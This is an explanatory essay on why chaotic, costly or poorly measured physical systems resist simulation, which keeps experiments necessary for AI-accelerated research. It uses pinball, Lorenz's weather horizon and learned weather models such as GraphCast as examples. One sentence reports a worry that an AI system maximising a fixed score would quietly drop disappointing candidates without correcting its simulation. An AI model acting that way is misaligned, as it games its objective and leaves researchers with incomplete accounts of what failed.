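# Limits that chaotic and hard-to-simulate physical systems place on AI-accelerated research

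## Why would automated research need physical experiments at all?

Automated research is research and development in which AI systems do most of the thinking, coding and planning. In 2026 these systems read the literature, write and run software, analyse data and suggest hypotheses far faster than people can. Experiments have not sped up to match. A cell culture grows at its own rate, and a clinical trial that measures survival over five years takes at least five years.

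Scientists and engineers can partly replace experiments with simulation, a computation that steps a model of a physical system forward in time or solves for the system's properties. When they can trust a simulation, they can learn how something behaves without building it, and research can move at the speed of computers. But there are many physical systems they can't simulate reliably. Some are chaotic, meaning that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially even though the laws are deterministic. Others would take too long to compute, or nobody has measured them well enough, or the available equations leave out something that matters. In all these cases, someone still has to run the experiment.

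### The research loop

Research in the natural sciences is a cycle in which researchers propose an explanation or a design, predict what should happen if it is right, test the prediction, and revise the idea based on the result. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's 1964 version, in which scientists guess a law, compute its consequences and compare them with experiment. Machines have been able to carry out the whole cycle since the 2000s. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in formal logic, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robotics, and adjusted the probability of each hypothesis.

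Today's language models help most with proposing hypotheses. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés and a team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. In 2024, before the result was published, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's AI agent. Within two days it returned five ranked explanations, with the team's own ranked first. Comparing two days with a decade somewhat overstates the AI's achievement, because much of the decade went into proving the right explanation, which Co-Scientist had only proposed alongside four others.

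AI also speeds up prediction, both by writing simulation code and through learned models, neural networks that predict a system's behavior with a fraction of the computation a simulation needs. Robots can run physical tests through the night, but as Google DeepMind concedes, automation does not shorten the time that cells take to grow or a reaction takes to finish.

Studies of how scientists use AI are consistent with this. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which covers 207,000 research sessions, also reports that use varies by research task. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists,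 who reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research.

The extra ideas then have to wait for laboratory testing. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44 percent of the scientists in the same survey said their main bottleneck (the task that limits overall progress however fast the other tasks become) had moved towards later stages such as experiments and data collection. About 41 percent said they had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. These are the scientists' own impressions, and recruitment through online panels may have drawn in heavy users of AI.

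Some of the delay around experiments comes from AI agents' weak judgement, which is a software problem. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, up to the moment of decision, and scored each agent's proposed next step against the laboratory's actual decision. The best agents, running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the scoring criteria. The laboratory's decision is an imperfect standard because a different experiment might have been as useful. One-sentence hints also showed that the agents already had much of the relevant knowledge. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in which the agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of cases and revised a hypothesis after a refutation in only 26 percent. Better models may remove these weaknesses, but they will not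 make cell cultures grow faster.

How much the physical test matters depends on the field. Bisht and colleagues roughly compare how long it takes to check a result. A proof checker in mathematics takes seconds. A calculation with density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energy and structure of molecules and materials from their electrons, takes hours. Trying to synthesise a material can take months. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that a biomedical test is often slow, costly and only partly informative, so one round of testing may settle little. AI systems that only reason never test their hypotheses physically. *Embodied Science* (2026) describes several whose hypotheses human experts assess without an experiment that could refute them.

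### What a simulation requires

To simulate a physical system, a researcher needs the right equations, values for their parameters, a measured starting state and enough computing power. For example, Newton's law of cooling gives the equation for a cup of coffee, which loses heat at a rate proportional to how much warmer it is than the room. The constant of proportionality is a parameter that depends on the cup, say 3 percent per minute. The starting state is the coffee's temperature, say 90°C in a room at 20°C. The coffee is 70 degrees warmer than the room, so it cools by about 2.1 degrees in the first minute, to 87.9°C. The calculation for the next minute starts from that temperature. Simulating half an hour takes thirty such steps, which a person could do by hand.

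King writes the general case as

*y* = *S*(*M*, *θ*, *x*, *u*)

where *S* is the simulator, *M* the model's equations or rules, *θ* the parameters, *x* the starting state and the conditions at the boundary (here, the room), *u* whatever the experimenter does to the system, such as putting a lid on the cup, and *y* the predicted observation. A simulation establishes that *y* follows, approximately, from the rest. Whether the coffee in the kitchen really has that temperature is a separate matter, and finding out takes a thermometer.

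Each input can be wrong. King lists uncertainty in the model's structure and parameter values, the starting and boundary conditions, measurement, and numerical approximation. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) gives nearly the same list and applies it to learned models too, so replacing the equations with a neural network does not remove these uncertainties. Neither list includes chaos, which enlarges existing errors but adds none of its own.

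### Four reasons why simulation fails

A break shot in pool is hard to predict because each collision amplifies small errors, even though physicists know the laws of collision, the balls are nearly identical, and a phone could do the arithmetic. Because the balls are round, a cue ball that arrives slightly to the left strikes at a different point and sends the next ball off at a noticeably different angle. If every collision multiplied an error tenfold, an error of a thousandth of a degree would reach a full degree after three collisions, and measuring ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only one collision. Weather amplifies small errors in a similar way. Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, notes that no single weather forecast can be reliable beyond a certain time.

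Caffeine is hard to simulate for a different reason, the size of the computation. The molecule's lowest energy is one fixed number that doesn't depend on a starting state. Finding it exactly means solving Schrödinger's equation for 102 electrons. Physicists have had that equation for a century, but Anandkumar estimates that current numerical methods would need more than the age of the universe to solve it exactly for a molecule of about a hundred electrons. Chemists therefore use approximations such as DFT, which introduce errors of their own.

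It is hard to predict when an old water pipe inside a wall will burst because information is missing. An engineer can calculate the bursting pressure from the pipe's diameter, the thickness of its wall and the strength of the metal, but after decades of corrosion nobody knows how thick the metal is at its thinnest spot. The error in the prediction is proportional to the error in the assumed thickness, so if the metal is 10 percent thinner than the engineer assumed, the pipe bursts at a pressure about 10 percent lower. The engineer can solve the problem by opening up the wall and measuring the pipe. Biologists are missing far more information and often cannot take the measurements they need. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls large sets of protein measurements that did not show which types of cell the proteins came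 from, where in the cell they were or at what phase of the cell's cycle.

A prediction can also fail because the model behind it is wrong. The school formula for a falling object gives 0.64 seconds for a drop of two metres, but a party balloon takes about two seconds because the formula leaves out the air. Measuring the height more precisely, using a faster computer or repeating the calculation would not correct the error.

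A wrong model can also match measurements if its parameters are adjusted to fit them. Researchers routinely make such adjustments to simulations, a process called calibration. Someone could lower the value of gravity in the school formula until it gave two seconds for the balloon's fall. The formula would then give four seconds for a drop four times as high, but a real balloon would take six or more because it soon stops accelerating. King therefore distinguishes calibration from validation, which compares a model with data not used in the fitting. Bisht and colleagues describe the same problem in the search for solid electrolytes, materials that would carry the ions in a solid-state battery. A simulation may predict that ions move quickly through a candidate material, yet a real sample may conduct poorly because the simulation left out the resistance at the boundaries between crystal grains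 or the unwanted compounds that form when the material is fired.

Only the pool table is chaotic in the technical sense, though people use the word for almost anything hard to predict. The four problems have different solutions. More computing power makes it possible to simulate larger molecules but barely helps predict the break shot. Better measurement solves the pipe problem and extends the pool forecast by a collision or two. The balloon needs a new equation, and it often takes an experiment to show that the old one is wrong. Many real systems have several of these problems at once. The atmosphere is chaotic, and its clouds are also too fine for today's global climate models to resolve, which Anandkumar counts among the biggest sources of uncertainty in climate change predictions.

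### Two roles for experiments

Some experiments test an existing prediction. Anandkumar describes how a learned model designed the inner shape of a medical catheter to stop bacteria from swimming upstream into the body. The design cut bacterial contamination about a hundredfold, and a single set of physical experiments was enough to validate it, whereas designers normally go through many rounds of trial and error.

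Fewer checks like this are needed as predictions improve, because fewer bad candidates reach the laboratory. Google DeepMind reports a small example from a search for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidates, and the AI system Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to show whether Peltz or Co-Scientist chooses better, but the tests were still needed to find out which of the AI's three drugs worked.

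Other experiments supply data that no reasoning could supply. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ingenious theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. A line of probability shows why more intelligence would not help much. Suppose that theories A and B assign the same probability to every observation so far. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then leaves the odds between them where they started:

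P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B)

A cleverer physicist might judge the starting odds better, by seeing that A is simpler, or might find an overlooked prediction where A and B differ and test it against existing data. Once those options run out, deciding between A and B requires building the bigger accelerator.

AI's best-known scientific successes rest on data from physical experiments. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence in seconds, but its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had measured over decades. Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, guesses that those measurements took 100,000 PhD-years.

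An experiment that checks a simulation can also supply new data. A failed check does this if someone uses the result to correct the simulation, but Bisht and colleagues worry that an AI system built to maximise a fixed score would drop the disappointing candidate without making the correction. Better simulations directly reduce the number of checks needed. They do much less to reduce the need for data that nobody has yet collected, and speeding up its collection requires choosing more informative experiments or running them faster.

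What share of research time goes to experiments of both kinds, and how far can that share shrink? Running more experiments in parallel helps only partly, because each has a latency, the time from start to result, and the next round of research often has to wait for that result. Views range from the extreme that AI will soon be intelligent enough to make experiments almost unnecessary to the extreme that experiments will keep research near its present pace however intelligent AI becomes.

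## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

In simple chaotic systems, such as the break shot in pool, measuring the starting state more precisely always extends the forecast, though only slightly. Systems like the atmosphere, which contain motions of many sizes, may have a limit beyond which even better measurements can't extend the forecast.

### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states of a system move apart. If a forecast starts with a small error δ₀, its error after a time *t* is roughly

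δ(*t*) = δ₀ e^(λ*t*)

The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ(*T*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time at which this happens:

*T* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is as large as the difference between two randomly chosen states of the system, *T* is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run statistics.

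Suppose that a system's errors double every day, which makes λ about 0.69 per day, and that the forecaster can tolerate an error a thousand times the initial one. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts ten days. Instruments a thousand times as precise would extend it to twenty days, and instruments a million times as precise would extend it to thirty. The length of the forecast therefore grows only linearly as precision grows exponentially. However, Brisch and Kantz (2019) point out in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* that the formula sets no absolute limit, because a small enough initial error would allow a forecast of any length.

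The formula is an idealisation because mathematicians define the Lyapunov exponent for infinitely small errors and infinitely long times, and *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions* (2017) notes that real forecasts never reach either limit. The growth rate also varies with the starting state. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) illustrates this with the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's 1963 model of three equations. A small ring of uncertainty doesn't grow at all for a while from some starting points, but soon spreads across most of the model's range from others. Weather forecasters find out which case they are in by running an ensemble, a set of simulations started from slightly different states, and seeing how far the results spread.

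### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Pinball is simple enough to work out by hand. In an article for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) considers three discs at the top of a pinball table, each with a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, with gaps *L* of 5 centimetres between them. The player wants the ball to keep bouncing between the discs.

Imagine two launches in exactly the same direction, with the second a tiny distance d*b*₀ to one side of the first. A ball that arrives a distance *b* off the disc's centre line meets the surface at an angle θ, where *b* = *R* sin θ. The sideways shift therefore changes the angle by dθ = d*b*₀/(*R* cos θ). Because a ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, its outgoing direction changes by twice that amount. The two paths then spread apart for at least the length of the gap, so at the next disc their separation is

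d*b*₁ ≥ 2*L* dθ = 2*L* d*b*₀/(*R* cos θ) ≥ (2*L*/*R*) d*b*₀ = 5 d*b*₀

The last step uses the fact that cos θ is never more than 1. Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so *N* bounces multiply it by at least 5^*N*. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows 244 million times in 12 bounces, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit a disc in the middle while the other missed it completely.

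The horizon formula gives the same answer if time is counted in bounces. λ is then ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce, and with Δ set to 2 centimetres, *T* is 11.9 bounces. A launcher ten times as precise would add ln 10/ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces. Improving a launcher's precision by a factor of a million, from a tenth of a millimetre to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces.

Twelve bounces is an approximate limit for real pinball. Heninger assumes perfect circles, a flat table without friction and a ball that starts in exactly the right direction, and relaxing any of these assumptions would probably shorten the forecast. But Heninger also treats the ball as a point. A real pinball is 27 millimetres wide, so its centre travels a shorter distance between discs, errors grow more slowly and the forecast could last several bounces longer.

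Heninger also justifies the atom-sized starting error by Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the quantum limit on how precisely an object's position and velocity can both be known. This seems to be a mistake. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than the width of an atom. An atom's width is still a reasonable limit, because nobody can machine a ball or a disc more smoothly than the atoms in its surface allow. The correction makes little difference to the conclusion, since ten million times the precision extends the prediction by only about ten bounces.

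### Lorenz's finite horizon

In 1969 Lorenz argued that some systems are harder to predict than any pinball table. The atmosphere contains eddies, or swirling motions, ranging from gusts to storm systems a thousand kilometres across, and the small ones change much faster than the large ones. Errors in the small eddies quickly grow as large as they can, a state called saturation. By then they have disturbed slightly larger eddies, where errors grow more slowly but can become bigger. The errors spread in this way to larger and larger eddies until they affect the whole storm system.

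*Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) estimates how quickly small-scale errors affect larger scales in weather forecasts. Errors at the smallest scales saturate within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have produced larger-scale errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind, which then double every three days, as initial errors of that size would. Perfect knowledge of the large-scale weather would therefore extend a forecast by only a day or so compared with knowing it to within a degree.

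Palmer explains why finer and finer measurement does not escape the problem. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and treats the air inside each cell as uniform. Suppose that the observations are perfect, and that a model with 10-kilometre cells can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the cells confines the error to smaller eddies, but if errors in those eddies grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days. Even with infinitely small cells the total would be

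(1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) × 7 days = 14 days

In ordinary chaos, each tenfold reduction in the initial error adds the same amount of time. Here each reduction adds less than the one before. Brisch and Kantz describe the difference with a growth rate that rises as the error *E* shrinks, *aE*^(−β), in place of a constant λ. The forecast time then becomes

*T* = (Δ^β − δ₀^β)/(*a*β)

which approaches the fixed value Δ^β/(*a*β) as δ₀ goes to zero. They fitted this rule to published error-growth data from an American weather model and found β of about 0.63 and *a* of about 0.1, with time in days and the saturated error set to 1. With those values, a forecast that starts with an error of one tenth lasts 12.2 days. Cutting the error to one hundredth extends the forecast to 15.0 days, one thousandth to 15.7 days, and no error at all to 15.9 days. The last of these figures is an extrapolation, because a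 model made of finite cells cannot show how errors behave at scales smaller than a cell.

Whether the sum has a limit depends on how much faster small eddies turn over. In three-dimensional turbulence, energy is spread over eddies of different sizes in what physicists call a −5/3 spectrum, and an eddy half as wide turns over in about 63 percent of the time. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* uses this scaling to show that the total time is finite, because 1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + … adds up to about 2.7. With a −3 spectrum, where small eddies hold much less energy, eddies of all sizes turn over equally fast, so each halving would add the same amount of time and the horizon would have no limit.

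The main technical objection to Lorenz's calculation, made in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he emphasised results for a −5/3 spectrum at the scale of large weather systems, where both theory and observation favour −3. This casts more doubt on his exact figures than on the existence of a limit, because whether the sum converges depends on the smallest eddies, where the −5/3 rule fits best.

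Others doubt that the smallest disturbances matter. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, argue that a butterfly cannot cause a distant tornado because friction between molecules damps the disturbance before it can spread. In a reply also published in *Butterfly effects*, Palmer calls their model plausible but heuristic, and says that nobody has rigorously proved or disproved Lorenz's effect. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that in simulations of two winter storms, the initial errors were strongest at the largest scales. This suggests that small errors in the large-scale weather often spoil a forecast before errors from the smallest eddies can spread to those scales. If so, measuring the large-scale weather better can still improve many forecasts.

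The best evidence that tiny disturbances do spread comes from Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence*. They simulated turbulence with no disturbance except the random motion of molecules, using values typical of the air near the ground. The noise spread upwards from the smallest eddies until the largest were unpredictable. For eddies larger than about 10 centimetres, the time this took depended only on their size and the rate at which the flow lost energy, not on the strength of the noise. Their formula gives about 2 seconds for eddies 10 centimetres across and 17 minutes for eddies a kilometre across. However, they used a simplified model with one number for each size of eddy, because no computer can solve the full equations for such turbulent air. It is still an open question whether real fluids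 behave the same way.

Recent mathematics has not settled the question of Lorenz's limit. In 2024 Palmer linked the limit to a then-unsolved problem, whether smooth flows always stay smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. It is now known that they do not. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a proof, written with heavy use of AI, that a flow can develop infinite speeds even when no outside force acts on it. But that proof concerns a single flow, whereas Lorenz's limit concerns how fast two nearly identical flows separate. Schneider (2026), in *Headlines and inside stories*, discusses an earlier proof that included an outside force and points out that real fluids stop obeying the equations before any speed becomes infinite, so the proof reveals little about ordinary turbulence.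 Tao (2026) had also predicted that solving the problem either way would not radically change how scientists model the weather.

### How widely horizons vary

Errors grow at very different speeds in different systems, and even at different scales of the same system. The pinball figure in this table is for a ball moving at one metre per second.

| System | How fast errors grow | Source |
|---|---|---|
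| Idealised pinball | At least fivefold every 0.05 seconds | Heninger |
| Air eddies 10 centimetres across | Unpredictable after about 2 seconds | Bandak and colleagues |
| Air eddies 1 kilometre across | Unpredictable after about 17 minutes | Bandak and colleagues |
| Cumulus clouds | Unpredictable after about an hour | Lorenz's 1969 model |
| Large weather systems | Errors double every 2 to 4 days | Lorenz |

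At these speeds the pinball forecast fails after about 0.6 seconds, while Lorenz put the limit for day-to-day weather at a few weeks. A short horizon is not an obstacle if the process a researcher cares about is even shorter. For example, a researcher can calculate where the pinball will be after three bounces.

The horizon also depends on how much detail the forecast includes. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, studied a set of equations that couples 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. They trained one neural network on the slow variables alone, a form of coarse-graining (leaving out small or fast details). Errors in that network's forecasts grew at about an eighth of the true system's rate, because it had learned the average effect of the fast variables without their errors. It also forecast the slow variables more accurately than a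 network trained on all the variables, but it cannot predict the fast ones.

### What remains predictable

Many chaotic systems still have reliable statistics past the prediction horizon. One example is the calculation that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Two runs that start at 0.3 and 0.300001 have nothing in common after about 20 steps, because the gap between them doubles at each step on average. Yet over thousands of steps, both runs average about 0.5 and spend about 20 percent of their steps below 0.1.

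Turbulence seems to have the same property. In simulations by Bandak and colleagues, individual flows were unpredictable, but the probabilities of different speeds settled into the same pattern whichever type of noise had disturbed the flow. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits even a superintelligence, but they also say that the energy spectra of fluids can remain predictable when much else does not. Such statistics are enough for many purposes. An aircraft designer, for example, needs the average drag on a wing and the range of forces it must survive, not the position of each eddy.

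Climate is the best-known case. Lorenz defines it as the long-term statistics of the weather, and distinguishes between forecasting how those statistics will change and working out how they would differ under other conditions, such as doubled carbon dioxide. Slowly changing parts of the system can help with forecasting. If a pattern of sea-surface temperatures lasts for months and favours certain kinds of weather, forecasters can say something about the coming season's average weather, even though they can't predict individual storms that far ahead.

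Predicting statistics still requires a good model. Many climate models represent clouds and other small-scale processes with fixed formulas, and Palmer argues that leaving out the randomness of these processes contributes to long-term errors, some substantial. Even in Lorenz's three-equation model from 1963, which switches irregularly between two patterns of motion, adding a little randomness makes the system stay in each pattern longer.

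In some systems, even the statistics are unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson write that the statistics may drift unpredictably over time, or that the system may have several stable patterns and settle into one depending on how it starts. Lorenz had seen the second case in laboratory experiments with rotating dishes of fluid, where the pattern that lasted could depend on chance. In 1975, nobody knew whether the Earth's climate works like this. Lorenz also described an intermediate case, in which a system stays in one pattern for a very long time and then switches, as the climate may do between ice ages and warm periods.

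Such systems are hard to study because a run that is too short gives misleadingly consistent results. A simulated century that begins in a warm period would show steady averages and no sign of ice ages. Lorenz concluded that a simulation meant to reveal long-term statistics should run for longer than the slow changes remain predictable, which was often impossible on the computers of the time. Similarly, a physical experiment that always starts the same way and stops early may record only one of the patterns the system can produce.

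## Has machine learning extended the limit of weather forecasting?

Weather forecasting is the best-measured test of how well AI can predict a chaotic system. Forecasters have detailed records going back decades, find out within days whether each prediction was right, and can compare learned models with physics-based ones on the same forecasts. The learned models are often more accurate, but they extend the range of useful forecasts by closer to a day than a week. The boldest result, skill a month ahead, comes from forecasts that researchers made after the weather had happened.

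### The origin of the two-week limit

The two-week figure is older than Lorenz's argument about small eddies, which explains why a limit might exist. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to 1966, when Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks, so a forecast that starts with a seventh of the largest possible error reaches that maximum in about two weeks.

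Later work has changed the two-week figure only modestly. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. In simulations detailed enough to represent thunderstorms, nearly identical starting states took about 17 days to diverge completely in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging an ensemble of forecasts cancels some of the random error and has extended measurable skill to about 23 days. The "two-week limit" is therefore a rough figure that depends on the region, the quantity being forecast and how accurate a forecast must be to count as useful.

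### How a learned weather model works

Where a physics-based weather model solves the equations of air flow, a learned model uses a neural network *N* that turns the state of the atmosphere, *x*, into its state a short time later:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *N*(*x*(*t*))

The time step Δ*t* is usually between 6 and 24 hours. To forecast ten days ahead in 6-hour steps, the computer runs the network forty times, using each output as the next input.

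Vonich and Hakim used a small version of GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that forecasts the weather. Its input is two states of the atmosphere six hours apart. Each state consists of the temperature, humidity, wind and a few other quantities at the surface and at 13 levels above it, on a grid with points one degree apart, or about five million numbers in all. GraphCast's developers trained it on the weather of 1979 to 2015. During training, a program compares the network's forecasts with what happened next, calculates how each of its 36.7 million parameters affected the squared error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce that error.

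GraphCast learned from a record of past weather called ERA5, which is a reanalysis. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it by combining past observations with a physics-based model, which fills the gaps between weather stations, balloons and satellites. So although GraphCast contains no equations of air flow, its training data came partly from a model that uses them.

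Neural networks have learned to forecast weather from about forty years of data, although Lorenz and others doubted that past data could ever be enough. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite one estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of records, but that estimate assumed a simpler method, which searches the past for a day when the whole atmosphere looked almost exactly as it does today and copies what followed. Such matches practically never occur. A neural network instead learns a general rule for how weather changes over one time step, and can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. Its success is a reason to be careful with claims that learning from data will never work for other systems.

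### Month-long forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim reversed the usual training procedure. They left GraphCast's parameters alone and adjusted the starting weather instead, using their knowledge of the weather that followed. They did this for 732 start times, midnight and noon (UTC) on every day of 2020, none of which GraphCast had seen in training. For each one, their program went through these steps:

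1. Start GraphCast from the ERA5 record and forecast two days.
2. Compare the forecast with ERA5 at every six-hour step and add up the squared errors.
3. Trace the total error back through the network to find how much each number in the starting states contributed, and change each number slightly to reduce the error.
4. Repeat this up to 100 times, then make the forecast three days longer and continue from the improved starting states, until the forecast covers 14 days.

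Step 3 is gradient descent, the same method that trains the network. If *L* is the total error and η sets the size of each change, the new starting state is

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*ᵢ − η ∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ

At ten days, forecasts from the adjusted states had 86 percent less squared error on average than forecasts from the original ERA5 states, which means a typical error was about 63 percent smaller. The smallest improvement in any case was 77 percent.

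For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and adjusted the starting states to fit 32 days of weather. The resulting forecasts predicted large-scale pressure patterns measurably better than chance for 33 days. They remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, which requires a correlation of at least 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal.

Nobody could have issued any of these forecasts at the time, because step 2 requires the weather of the following weeks. A chaotic model is especially easy to fit in hindsight, since a tiny change at the start can lead it almost anywhere. The calculation that repeatedly replaces *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) is an extreme example. Let a value below 0.5 stand for heads and a value above 0.5 for tails. Starting from 0.2 gives 0.2, 0.64, 0.92, 0.29 and 0.82, which stand for heads, tails, tails, heads, tails. Every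 sequence of coin tosses, however long, has a starting number that reproduces it, if the number can have enough digits. Someone who has already tossed the coin can work out that number, but it won't help them predict the next toss.

Vonich and Hakim had much less freedom than this. The two starting states contain only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce, although the constraint is weaker than this percentage suggests because the weather at one step resembles the weather at the next. The adjustments were also no larger than the errors forecasters normally make in estimating the state of the atmosphere.

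If the adjustments only made the starting states more accurate, they should improve another model's forecasts about as much as GraphCast's. Vonich and Hakim tested the adjusted states in Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei with a different design. After four days, the adjustments reduced squared error by 21 percent in Pangu-Weather, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast, and made some Pangu-Weather forecasts worse. The two researchers had earlier found similar gains in both models, but that study covered a single heatwave and this one used a larger sample. Part of the gap arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two starting states and has no input for vertical air movement. But the gap also suggests that many of the adjustments corrected errors in GraphCast rather than errors in the measured weather.

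The experiment therefore shows that there are starting states from which GraphCast follows the real weather for about a month, but it doesn't provide a way to find them beforehand. The average adjustment across all 732 cases, which slightly strengthens the tropical circulation, would be easy to apply in advance, but adding it to the ordinary starting states reduced the error by only 1 to 2 percent over 30 days. Most of the remaining adjustment was specific to each date, and adjustments for dates more than a day or two apart had little resemblance to each other. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can identify good starting states in real time.

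### The missing butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be easier to predict than the real atmosphere, in which case its month-long forecasts would be weak evidence about the atmosphere's own limit. Selz and Craig (2023) gave the first evidence that learned models have this problem, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* They took five slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021, shrank the differences to a thousandth of the normal measurement uncertainty, and ran each version through the learned model Pangu-Weather and ICON, a German physics-based model.

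In ICON, run with cells 2.5 kilometres wide, small enough to represent thunderstorms, the energy of the initially tiny differences in wind grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. In Pangu-Weather it only tripled in three days, because small differences grew at about the same rate as large ones. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, there would be no absolute limit on how far ahead it could be forecast.

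A follow-up study, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026), tested six learned models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, small differences in the starting conditions did not grow quickly at first. In GraphCast they did, but the differences appeared all over the globe instead of where it was raining, and came from rounding errors in the graphics processors that ran the model. Two other models, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, lost their fast growth completely when run on ordinary processors. In ICON, a physics-based model, each further reduction in the starting differences extended the forecast by less, towards a limit of 12 to 13 days.

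Those tests used one starting date and judged the learned models against another simulation. Vonich and Hakim favour a different interpretation, that small-scale errors barely affect large weather systems and the learned models correctly leave out the fast error growth. Their forecasts did follow the real weather, which supports their interpretation, but only after fitting in hindsight. Direct observation can't settle the question because, as Selz and Craig pointed out in 2023, that would take an exact copy of the Earth with one tiny disturbance added.

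The missing effect hardly matters for everyday forecasting yet, because larger errors usually make a forecast inaccurate first. According to Selz and Craig, the smallest disturbances would become the main problem only if forecasters reduced the errors in their starting conditions to 10 or 20 percent of their present size.

Newer learned models are probabilistic, producing an ensemble of possible outcomes instead of one forecast. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined 50 forecasts from each of four such models, again starting on 26 June 2021. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger weather systems, as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that the models still do not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. The evidence is clearest for NeuralGCM, which combines a neural network with conventional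 equations for large-scale flow. Its forecasts began with very small differences at the finest scales, and these did not grow. The other three models began with small-scale differences already about as large as they could get, so this experiment could not show how fast smaller ones would have grown. In those three, energy also did not pass from small to large scales as it does in a physics-based model.

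### Accuracy from leaving things out

Selz and Craig suspected that the networks lacked the butterfly effect because of their training data. A reanalysis contains errors about a thousand times larger than the differences they tested, so a network trained on it has no examples of how a tiny disturbance grows. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that this can't be the whole explanation, because the butterfly effect was still missing when they trained networks on the output of a simplified climate model, which has no measurement errors. They blame coarse-graining, which here means storing the weather only on a coarse grid and every few hours. Even a perfect record stored this way leaves out the fast, small-scale motions.

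The evidence comes from the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations with slow and fast variables. The researchers trained 12 networks that differed only in their training data, which either included or omitted the fast variables and recorded the system at longer or shorter intervals. Networks trained on more complete data behaved more like the true system but forecast it less accurately. In the network trained on the most complete data, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the true system. Its forecasts of the slow variables had about seven times as much error as those of the network trained on the coarsest data.

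Finer detail usually improves a physics-based model, because such a model needs a formula for everything its grid leaves out, and those formulas are a major source of error. A neural network doesn't need them, so putting the fast motions back mainly adds their rapid error growth.

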